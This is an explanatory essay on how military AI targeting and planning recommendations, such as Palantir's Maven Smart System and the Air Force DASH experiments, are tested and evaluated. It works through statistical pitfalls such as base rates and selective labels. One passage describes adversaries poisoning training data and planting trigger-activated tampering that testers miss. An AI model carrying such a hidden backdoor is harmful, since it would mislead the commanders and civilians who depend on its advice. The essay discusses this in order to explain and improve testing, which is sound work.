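# Testing military AI recommendations before they are trusted, and governing their use

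## What is a military AI recommendation, and what does testing one mean?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to inform or advise a military decision that a person formally makes. Military staffs have used computers to store and display information for decades, but the newer systems also propose objects to attack, rank the aircraft or guns that could attack them, and draft plans for a commander to approve. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes tools that process large volumes of data and generate recommendations for people throughout the chain of command. These systems differ from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets with no further human action. Because a person decides whether to act on a decision-support system's advice, testing one means finding out both whether the advice is worth following and what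 happens when a hurried officer receives it.

An output is what a model returns about the world, such as a label, a score, a location or a summary of an intercepted call. Someone can in principle check it against fact, for example by confirming whether there is a truck in the clearing. A recommendation is a proposal that someone do something. It rests on outputs, but also on aims, constraints, the lives and resources at stake, and the available alternatives, so "attack the truck before dark" can be poor advice even when the model has located the truck correctly. Two very common kinds of recommendation are target nominations and courses of action. A target nomination proposes a person, object or place for attack, before lawyers and commanders have approved anything. A course of action is one of several possible military plans for reaching the commander's aim.

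### From sensor data to effect

In an illustrative case from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in their area. The system draws on intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts from civilians who have noticed troops moving. Any of these data can be wrong before a model processes them. An enemy can feed a sensor false signals, and records can go out of date. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed that a building once inside an Iranian base had become a school, and the old entry carried through to a strike in 2026.

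Models then turn the data into outputs, such as the locations of vehicles or a headquarters, each with a score. A model can mislabel an object unlike anything in its training data. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), says that models in service are certain to meet conditions their training did not cover. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add the risk of sabotage. An adversary who corrupts the training data can instil errors that are hard to spot afterwards. A tampered model can also behave normally until some trigger appears in the field, so a tester who never presents the trigger will miss the tampering.

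The next step is the recommendation, in this case a ranked target list. Each entry carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. This step can introduce new kinds of error, because the ranking can be wrong even when every detection is right. Training may have rewarded the system for favouring easily confirmed targets over important ones. A system tuned to follow doctrine may do badly against an enemy with irregular tactics, and harm estimates may drift towards what operators hope to read. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that experimenters have observed failures of these kinds in frontier AI models and that such failures could plausibly affect military systems. The experiments do not show how often they happen in service.

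An analyst asks an AI system for options to strike a target, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only forces already on station. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a revised estimate of civilian harm. The target is the same, but the best recommendation has changed because the time left and the available weapons have changed.

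The authorising commander and a military lawyer make the decision, weighing the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. They may accept the proposal with too little checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, or because it fits what they already believed. They are also choosing from a list the system drew up, so an officer who rejects all three options on the screen may never learn of a fourth.

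The effect comes last, and somebody has to establish what it was. Damage assessment also uses sensors, and a burnt-out decoy can look much like a burnt-out launcher. If the assessors start from the mistaken identification of the decoy as a launcher, they will record a success.

All this happens inside a staff process much older than the software. Defense One, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, divides it into six steps. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for units. Department policy still requires people to select every target.

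Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, has this process in mind when he denies that AI picks the targets. His denial is fair as a description of formal authority. But *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports that, by Sankar's figures, planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Lawyers and commanders still come after the planner, but at that pace it is hard to see how the planner could do much more than accept what the system has prepared.

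### The Maven Smart System

The main real example of such a system is Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when American drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

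The platform puts on one map the feeds that analysts once consulted on separate machines, sometimes as printouts. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. When a user selects one, an algorithm can propose and rank the weapons available for a strike. The user can compare them by time, distance and fuel, and can order the strike and watch the result from the same interface. The yellow box is an output and the ranking is a recommendation, and the platform could do one very well and the other poorly.

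CSIS says the platform can speed up targeting with no loss of rigour or judgement. Its best public figure is from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting cell of about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. This is strong evidence that the platform saves labour. CSIS gives no comparable figure for how often the nominations were correct, so its claim about judgement has much weaker support.

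The US Marine Corps describes the Maven Smart System as government-owned and contractor-operated, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Control of Maven has moved several times within the Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since 2025, though its statutory name is unchanged). In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of Maven move to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) records that the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025. The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026.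 That November, spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

More than 20,000 people reportedly used the platform in May 2025. A senior official gave later figures of about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the campaign against Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its order covers. Many of these users probably never see a target nomination, since the platform now also handles logistics, force readiness and budgeting data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

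Language models came late to Maven. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring its model Claude onto classified networks, where it ran through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform software. Accounts differ on what such models do in Maven. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop possible courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One, again drawing on Joshi, describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate other modules and does not directly supply targeting recommendations. Both accounts may be right, since they may describe different tasks. On Batir's account, a language model writes part of the advice, so testing only the vision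 models would leave that part untested.

Maven has since stopped using Claude. Anthropic refused contract wording that would permit any lawful use of the model, and held to its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September 2026 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) recounts how the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that month that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. In October Sankar said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Users who build AI applications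 pick the model, so two headquarters could put the same question to the same platform and receive advice from different models.

### A fictional nomination tool

Maven runs on classified networks and is too large for simple calculations, so this section and later ones use a fictional tool instead. It screens 10,000 objects in an area of operations, mostly vehicles and buildings, of which 100 are military and 9,900 are not. The tool outputs a score for each object and nominates every object whose score passes a threshold set by its users. Testers know which 100 objects are military in a trial, but nobody knows this in operations. Because so few of the objects are military, some familiar measures are misleading. For example, a tool that nominated nothing would be useless, but it would still classify 99 percent of the objects correctly.

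### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the fielding decision, which everyday speech runs together. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. For the fictional tool, someone runs it over the 10,000 objects and records which ones it nominates. Evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, for example that the tool must find at least 90 of the 100 military objects. An authority that is usually outside the test organisation then decides whether to field the system, weighing the evaluation together with operational need, cost and schedule. That authority may decide to field a system even when the evidence is weak. One speaker told the National Academies committee that an AI system's performance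 may be so compelling that leaders will field it without full trust or a complete explanation of how it works.

Verification means checking whether the builders built the system as specified, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose. Suppose the fictional tool finds 92 of the 100 military objects and so meets its specification. If the commander needed air-defence launchers and the tool mostly finds supply trucks, it has passed verification but failed validation.

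Developmental testing runs throughout acquisition. It helps engineers find and fix faults, and it checks the system against its technical specifications and the contract, so it supplies much of the evidence for verification. The contractor and the government's programme office usually do the early work. In the US Air Force, the Air Force Test Center carries out developmental testing, and its 96th Test Wing leads testing of command-and-control systems. Operational testing measures whether typical users accomplish their mission with the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, so it is more relevant to validation. Testers independent of the developers run it, and each American service has an agency to do this.

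An aircraft traditionally goes through developmental testing first, and returns to the engineers if it fails. If it passes, it moves on to operational testing, and if it passes that too, it goes to the field. The National Academies committee found that this sequence, which had served the Air Force well for 70 years, fails for AI because models need retraining and fresh evaluation whenever conditions change. The committee cited Project Maven as one of the few examples it knew of AI in major Air Force programmes. The Air Force had added that capability after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process.

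Testers also need to define what they are testing. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent (the model plus the memory, tools and control loop around it) and the deployed system, which includes the operators and their organisation. They have in mind projects such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June 2026, whose AI agents are to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. A good test result for the model doesn't show how a tired targeting cell will use it. Engineers address such gaps with an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence that bears on them, and an argument that connects the two. If they claim that the fictional tool works in a forested theatre but their evidence comes from a desert trial, they have to explain why the desert results apply to the forest.

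### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude toward a system, and users can be wrong about whether the system is trustworthy. According to the National Academies, air crews trust a new aircraft from the start because they know the test community's record and the standard sequence of flight tests. AI has no such record yet, and their committee preferred the term "justified confidence", which users build from evidence, task by task, and which may rise or fall.

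The committee adopted a definition of trustworthiness by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses. A system is trustworthy to the extent that, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well and avoids doing undesirable things, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. Because the last condition depends on the users and their training, testing the software alone cannot establish that a system is trustworthy.

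Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its accuracy on the case at hand justifies. Suppose the fictional tool's nominations are correct nine times in ten on open ground but only half the time in woodland. An analyst who knows this and checks the woodland nominations more carefully has calibrated trust. An analyst who knows only the tool's average accuracy and applies it everywhere relies on the tool too little on open ground and too much in woodland.

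Public remarks about Maven mostly concern trust. Michael said that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. These remarks describe preference and speed, and don't show whether the new models' advice was better or worse than Claude's.

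## How does judging a recommendation differ from judging an output?

A tester can check whether an object labeled "rocket launcher" is one by looking at it, but that won't show whether the staff should have attacked it that afternoon. Some writers don't separate these two questions. An International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report on military decision support calls analyses, recommendations and predictions all "outputs". This usage is harmless when describing software, but it can lead a tester to treat accurate labels as evidence of good advice.

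Civilian institutions already conflate judging an output with judging a recommendation. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how people label data for machine learning, gives the example of courts that use predictions of reoffending to decide bail, sentencing and probation. The predictions address the factual question of whether someone will reoffend, but whether to lock that person up is a normative question. The study finds that such uses rest on an implicit assumption that a system which predicts the facts is a suitable aid to the judgement.

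A recommendation can be bad even when every output behind it is right, as with the truck in the clearing. It can also be good when one of those outputs is wrong. For example, a system might mistake a command vehicle for a fuel truck and recommend watching it, which could be the best choice for either vehicle. So a tester can't grade a recommendation by averaging the grades of the outputs behind it.

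Good advice can also end badly. If a staff attacks only objects that are 97 percent likely to be military, about three in every hundred attacks will hit something civilian, even though the staff followed the same sound rule each time. Unlike a false label, which was wrong from the start, a recommendation that led to a wrong strike may have been the best one available given what the staff knew. A strike based on a reckless recommendation may also happen to hit a launcher. A tester can therefore learn little about the quality of the advice from one outcome, and needs many comparable cases or a good record of what the staff knew at the time.

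### From a flag to a nomination

The fictional tool is poorly designed because it nominates every object whose score passes its users' threshold. At the current threshold, its sensitivity is 90 percent, so it flags 90 of the 100 military objects. Its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, so it also flags 495 of the 9,900 civilian objects. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15 percent, are correct.

Because there are 99 civilian objects for every military one, even a low error rate on civilian objects can produce more false flags than correct ones. Statisticians call the military share of all the objects, here 1 percent, the base rate. If a test range held 5,000 military and 5,000 civilian objects, the same tool with the same error rates would flag 4,500 of the military objects and 250 of the civilian ones, and 95 percent of its flags would be right. That figure depends as much on the mix of objects on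 the range as on the tool.

If a second source, such as intercepted radio traffic, has a sensitivity of 90 percent, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and mistakes that are independent of the tool's, it will also flag 81 of the 90 military objects and about 5 of the 495 civilian ones. Of the 86 objects that both sources flag, 81 are military, or about 94 percent, so "Military, 94 percent" is now an accurate output.

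Whether 94 percent is enough to recommend a strike depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let p be the probability that the object is military, L(wrong) the loss from striking a civilian object, and L(miss) the loss from leaving a military one alone. Correct choices count as costing nothing. A strike then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L(wrong), and leaving the object alone has an expected loss of p × L(miss). Striking is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

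p > L(wrong) / (L(wrong) + L(miss))

If the staff consider a wrong strike 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold for nominating an object is 20/21, or just over 95 percent. The confirmed objects fall below it, so the output "military, 94 percent" should not become a nomination. Striking all 86 objects would produce a loss of about 100 units, from five wrong strikes at 20 units each, while striking none would produce a loss of 81. A commander who accepts the same facts but considers a wrong strike only ten times as bad as a miss has a threshold of 91 percent and should nominate all 86.

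The 94 percent also depends on the two sources being independent. Suppose both look up each building in the same database, which still lists 50 buildings as barracks although they have since become housing. Both sources then wrongly flag all 50. The second source's false-alarm rate of 1 percent means 99 mistakes across the whole area, including these 50. The other 49 fall at random, and about two of them land on objects that the tool has also wrongly flagged. The two sources now agree on 81 military objects and 52 civilian ones, so only 61 percent of the confirmed objects are military. Striking them all would result in a loss of more than 1,000 units.

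The screen would still show 94 percent. Each source would have the same error rates as before when tested alone, so only a test of the two together, on objects with out-of-date records, would expose the problem. For example, American intelligence apparently still had a school on file as part of an Iranian base, and a second system that read the same file would have confirmed the mistake.

### Options that never reach the screen

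So far the staff could only strike each object or leave it alone. Suppose they could also watch each of the 86 objects for another hour, which would show what it was, though three in ten of the military ones would escape in the meantime. The staff would lose about 24 units by watching, against 81 by leaving the objects alone and 100 by striking them. A system that offered only the two original options would be right to recommend leaving the objects alone, and a test that compared its choice only with the other option on its list would mark it correct, even though the staff would lose more than three times as much as they would by watching.

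Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A test of the advice therefore needs a list of options from people who have not seen the system's list, whether the advice is scored by expert panels or in wargames.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out what a score must include to reflect a neglected option. In their example, a judge can release an arrestee, with or without supervision, or detain them until trial. A standard score counts only what happened and the burden of the chosen measure. Any two detentions that end without a new crime get the same score, even if one of the arrestees would have stayed out of trouble under supervision. A counterfactual score also counts what would have happened under the other options, so it can add a penalty for each milder option that would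 have worked as well. The military equivalent is a strike that silences a radar when jamming would also have silenced it.

Nobody sees what the unchosen options would have led to, so evaluators have to estimate it. Koch and Imai assume that the recorded facts fully explain the decision-maker's choice. Under that assumption, they prove that evaluators can estimate differences in average counterfactual loss only if the score adds up a separate term for each option's outcome. With two options, every score of this form ranks decision rules exactly as some standard score would, where a standard score counts only the chosen option's outcome. But with three or more, it can lead evaluators to prefer a rule that no standard score would support. Military staffs usually have more than two options, so even a complete record of how the chosen ones turned out may be the wrong basis for ranking systems.

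### Outcomes seen only for the actions taken

The record is also a biased sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem, again using the example of bail. Researchers learn whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases the defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

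In targeting, striking an object usually draws attention to it that it would not otherwise have received. Suppose a staff strikes the 86 confirmed objects and assessors later identify every one correctly. The record will show 81 right and 5 wrong, but not the 19 military objects that the staff left alone, and it would look the same if they had left 190. A tester can use such a record to calculate how often accepted nominations were right, but not how many targets the system missed. Random audits of rejected and unflagged objects can supply some of the missing information.

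The bias is worse when the decision-maker has information that the system lacks. Suppose the second source is an informant who speaks only to the commander, and no one enters the reports in the database. The commander approves 86 of the tool's 585 flags, and 81 of them prove to be military. A tester who looks only at the approved strikes will conclude that the tool's flags are right 94 percent of the time, when the true figure is 15 percent. If another unit then acted on the flags without an informant, about 85 percent of its strikes would hit civilian objects. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden influences leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

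Statistical corrections exist, but they need strong assumptions. When decision-makers have private information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for an algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, it assumes that the recorded facts explain which outcomes researchers see, and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome seen. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because some cases are so easy that people always decide them the same way. If commanders never strike vehicles parked beside hospitals, their records hold no strike outcomes for such vehicles, and reweighting other cases cannot show how good the tool's nominations there would be.

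### Comparing decisions with and without the advice

It is more useful to test how people's decisions with the advice compare with those they would make without it. An accurate tool adds nothing if officers overrule it in the cases where it is right, and a mediocre one may do little harm if they know when to ignore it. Nobody can identify these cases by measuring only the tool's accuracy.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a trial of this kind at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment used criminal history and age to score each arrestee's risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime. The scores, combined with other information, produced a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. Court staff ran the tool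 on every case but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. Arrestees probably did not know whether the judge had seen the scores, so the advice could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision.

Random assignment avoids much of the selective-labels problem. The researchers could not count the people who had to post cash bail needlessly, because nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. But the share of arrestees who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. The researchers can count those who receive a signature bond, and the rest have to post cash bail needlessly. If the advice raises the share of arrestees who receive a signature bond and commit no new crime,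 the share who post cash bail needlessly must fall by the same amount.

For example, in the data from Imai and colleagues, 494 of 943 arrestees (52.4 percent) in the group without the advice received a signature bond and committed no new crime. With the advice, 503 of 948 (53.1 percent) did. Needless cash bail must therefore have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points, although its level in either group is unknown. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

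Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial and found that the tool's advice influenced the judge's decisions but did not significantly improve them. According to the longer preprint of the same paper, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation, and in 24.5 percent when the judge had. An evaluator who treated agreement with the tool as success would have counted this as progress, which is a reason to measure reliance separately from decision quality.

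The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits on how its decisions would compare with the judge's. They could still show that the tool alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, as would Llama 3, an open-weight language model that was recent at the time of the study but is now well out of date. The only cases they found in which showing the judge the advice would help involved arrestees with high scores on every risk. A rule limited to those cases would cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

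These are interim results from one county, covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and the researchers offer them to illustrate the method. The results can't show whether targeting advice helps a military staff, but the same design should work for testing that. Suppose a headquarters divides 10,000 objects at random into two halves and gives the staff the tool's advice for only one half. The staff strike 45 military objects with the advice and 38 without it. They must have missed about seven fewer with the advice, even if nobody ever learns how many military objects there were. Assessors can count the wrong strikes in each half directly if they can tell what the staff hit.

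Some of the trial's assumptions would be harder to meet in war. The researchers assumed that advice in one case did not affect another, and used only each person's first arrest to make this more plausible. A targeting cell that sees the tool's advice on some objects may start to judge others differently, and a strike on one launcher will make the rest move. Assigning the advice by shift or headquarters would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare, so the trial would have to be longer. Commanders may also refuse to withhold advice they believe in during combat, and the comparison then has to take place in exercises.

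### Setting a price on a wrong strike

The threshold calculation requires a number for how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target, and setting one raises serious objections. It may be impossible to measure human lives against military advantage. Even if it is possible, no single ratio will fit every case, since one missed launcher may never fire and another may destroy a battalion. Writing the number into software may also make a moral choice look like a technical setting, so that no commander feels responsible for it.

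The usual reply is that any threshold for action already implies a ratio. A staff that nominates objects at probability p acts as if a wrong strike were at most p/(1 − p) times as bad as a miss. The maximum ratio is 4 at 80 percent, 9 at 90 percent, and 99 at 99 percent. A staff that acted on the fictional tool's flags alone, where the probability is 15 percent, would be treating a wrong strike as less than a fifth as bad as a miss. Few commanders would probably defend that ratio if they saw it.

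Rules that mention no probability have the same problem. "Strike only what two independent sources confirm" protects civilians much less where military objects are rare. In the fictional area, a staff could follow the rule only if it considered a wrong strike at most about 16 times as bad as a miss. In an area with 1,000 military objects among the 10,000, the same two sources would be right 99.4 percent of the time, and a staff could follow the rule even if it considered a wrong strike 180 times as bad as a miss.

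An evaluation that leaves out how bad each outcome is still favors some decisions over others. Imai and colleagues' model of bail gives one weight to a new crime or a missed court date, and another to needless harshness. If both weights are zero, the best policy in the model is the largest bail for everyone.

This reply seems right to me, but it doesn't show that a commander may trade civilian lives at whatever ratio the staff prefer. The law forbids some attacks regardless of the calculation, and a system can apply those prohibitions before it compares any losses. The calculation also doesn't have to treat all deaths alike. Koch and Imai discuss a "do no harm" loss for medicine, which counts killing a patient as worse than failing to give a treatment that would have saved one. But this loss depends on what would have happened to the same person both with and without the treatment. Nobody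 can observe both, so the data can usually give only a range for it.

Testers don't have to choose the ratio themselves. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), a companion to Koch and Imai's paper, argues that such choices express decision-makers' ethical judgements and legal duties, and that statisticians should not prescribe them. Ben-Michael and colleagues accordingly report results for every ratio from 0.01 to 100. The judge alone did better than the tool alone if needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, so the tool was not shown to be better at any ratio in the range. A tester could similarly report that the fictional tool's confirmed flags justify a nomination only if the commander considers a wrong strike at most 16 times as bad as a miss.

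## How can a recommended course of action be scored?

In a trial, testers can check the fictional tool's flags against a list of the military objects, but a battle plan has no single correct answer to check against. Two good planners can study the same map, recommend different plans and both be right. Testers can instead check a plan against fixed limits, compare it with what people produce, show it to experts, play it out in a simulation, have another AI model grade it, or ask the system the same question again. Each method measures something narrower than whether the advice is good.

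### Fixed limits

The simplest test is whether a plan is possible and permitted. For example, aircraft need enough fuel to get home, the target has to be in range, and the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) have to allow the attack. A plan that fails any of these checks is unusable, whatever its other merits. Software can check thousands of plans this way.

But such a check catches only the limits that somebody wrote down. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, whose team ran a 2025 US Air Force experiment, gives the example of a tool that picks an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. That plan would pass any check of fuel and range, but the weapon might never find its target.

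This method works for only some legal limits. Software can check a target against a no-strike list, but deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage requires judgement. A "lawful" flag from software therefore covers only the rules that can be checked against a list.

### Comparison with human planners: the DASH experiments

The Air Force ran General Claude's experiment as part of a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software teams built tools for one step of battle management, and crews who direct aircraft and weapons in combat tried the tools in simulations.

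In the first sprint, in April 2025, crews had to decide how to respond to something in the battle area, such as by attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario unaided, then similar ones with the new tools. According to SIGNAL Media's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*, decisions took a seventh of the time with the tools. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. Since the crews used the tools second, practice may account for some of the gain.

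The second sprint, in July, tested tools from six companies and one Air Force team on choosing weapons for targets. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, gave the results in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The tools made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many. Their error rate was again about the same as people's. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70 percent of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised that above 90 percent. If a tool offers 300 options for a problem and 70 percent are valid, the other 90 are invalid, and somebody has to notice if the tool ranks one of them first.

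According to General Claude, the tools in the same sprint produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that AI was 400 times faster per plan. The time to produce a set of plans fell by a factor of 120, which is also far from Ohlund's factor of 16. None of these numbers appears to include the time people need to check the plans. Claude said that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that their faults were subtle. Subtle faults take longer to find than absurd ones, so leaving out checking time will overstate the time saved.

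The third sprint began in September 2025 and produced the most quoted result. American, Canadian and British operators worked on whole courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48 percent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The tools were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

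Ohlund himself gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks, had to absorb about 20 pages of new documents, and worked under pressure with one hour available. The company behind the winning tool had converted every spreadsheet and narrative in the briefing into a form its software could read.

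The 48 percent was therefore measured on people doing unfamiliar work, and an experienced staff on its own equipment would probably have done better. The experiment was realistic in one respect, because staffs in real wars also face unfamiliar problems with too little time. Giving a software company time to clean the data first seems less realistic.

The 97 percent is also the best tool's score, and Henley gives no scores for the others. Choosing the top tool after seeing the scores overstates how good it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce valid plans 80 percent of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. The top tool will score about 89 percent on average, purely by luck. Luck can't explain a lead of 49 points over people, but a service that bought one of the other tools might get much worse advice than the 97 percent suggests.

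Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges, defines "viable", or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to take part, lists speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as measures. It also asks how many decision opportunities the human-machine team would miss and how error-free its decisions would be. The published comparison, however, is between options that software and people produced separately, not as a team.

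In ordinary usage, a viable plan is one that could work. It may still lose more aircraft or kill more civilians than another viable plan, or serve an aim the commander has since dropped. A plan can also be rated viable when the best option is missing from the list. The share of viable plans is also an odd thing to compare, because a commander carries out only one plan. If a crew offers three plans and each independently has a 48 percent chance of being viable, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one is, but that helps only if someone can tell which one.

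The scoring may have missed some faults because the simulation could not fully represent weather. Staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves, and a plan that ignored cloud might still have passed. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that units could execute.

The 2026 experiments have so far added little information about the quality of recommended courses of action. In May the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third drafted courses of action. Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each tool were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. In DefenseScoop's *Air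 Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), Ohlund reported much faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint but gives no figure for valid plans. In that article, Ohlund spoke of giving crews problems with "no perfect answer", for which viability would be an even weaker standard.

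### Expert ratings

Blind rating, in which experts mark plans without knowing who or what wrote them, removes one source of bias, but it doesn't make the experts agree. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight language models on questions of nuclear policy, and two international relations specialists then read some of the answers blind and independently. For one task, the specialists matched each of 40 free-text proposals to the nearest action on a fixed list. Both chose the model's usual answer in 20 cases, and only one did in another eight. Those eight disagreements were only about what the model had proposed, and the specialists would probably have disagreed more about whether it was wise.

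Wargamers have long dealt with disagreement of this kind. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes one method, in which each expert privately estimates a move's chance of success, all reveal their estimates at once, and the group uses the median. Someone also records the spread, since a plan that half the experts rate at 90 percent and half at 10 percent is very different from one they all rate at 50 percent. The method doesn't correct for a prejudice the experts share. If they all learned the same doctrine, they may underrate an unusual plan that would have worked.

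Experts can also rate the wrong thing. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), Brazilian fighter pilots rated an assistant's answers to five questions drawn from a published tactics manual. On one question, every pilot gave every model the same mark, so that question couldn't distinguish between the models. The manual also contained the answers, so the ratings assess the assistant's outputs and are little evidence of whether it could plan a fight.

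### Simulations and their umpires

Unlike a real war, a simulation can play out the same situation under each option, including those nobody would have chosen. But the score then depends on the simulator as well as the plan. If engineers tune a planning tool against the same simulator that grades it, the tool can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In *Improving battle planning through AI*, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asks for ways to separate judging plans from making them, using simplified models that run quickly. Separation should reduce this problem, although a simplified model has its own gaps and may also omit conditions such as cloud cover.

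When the result can't be calculated from physics, as in a political crisis, an umpire has to decide what each move achieves. This umpire is increasingly a language model. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whom Epstein cites, calls the umpire the game's "dominant player" because everyone else has to act within the world the umpire describes.

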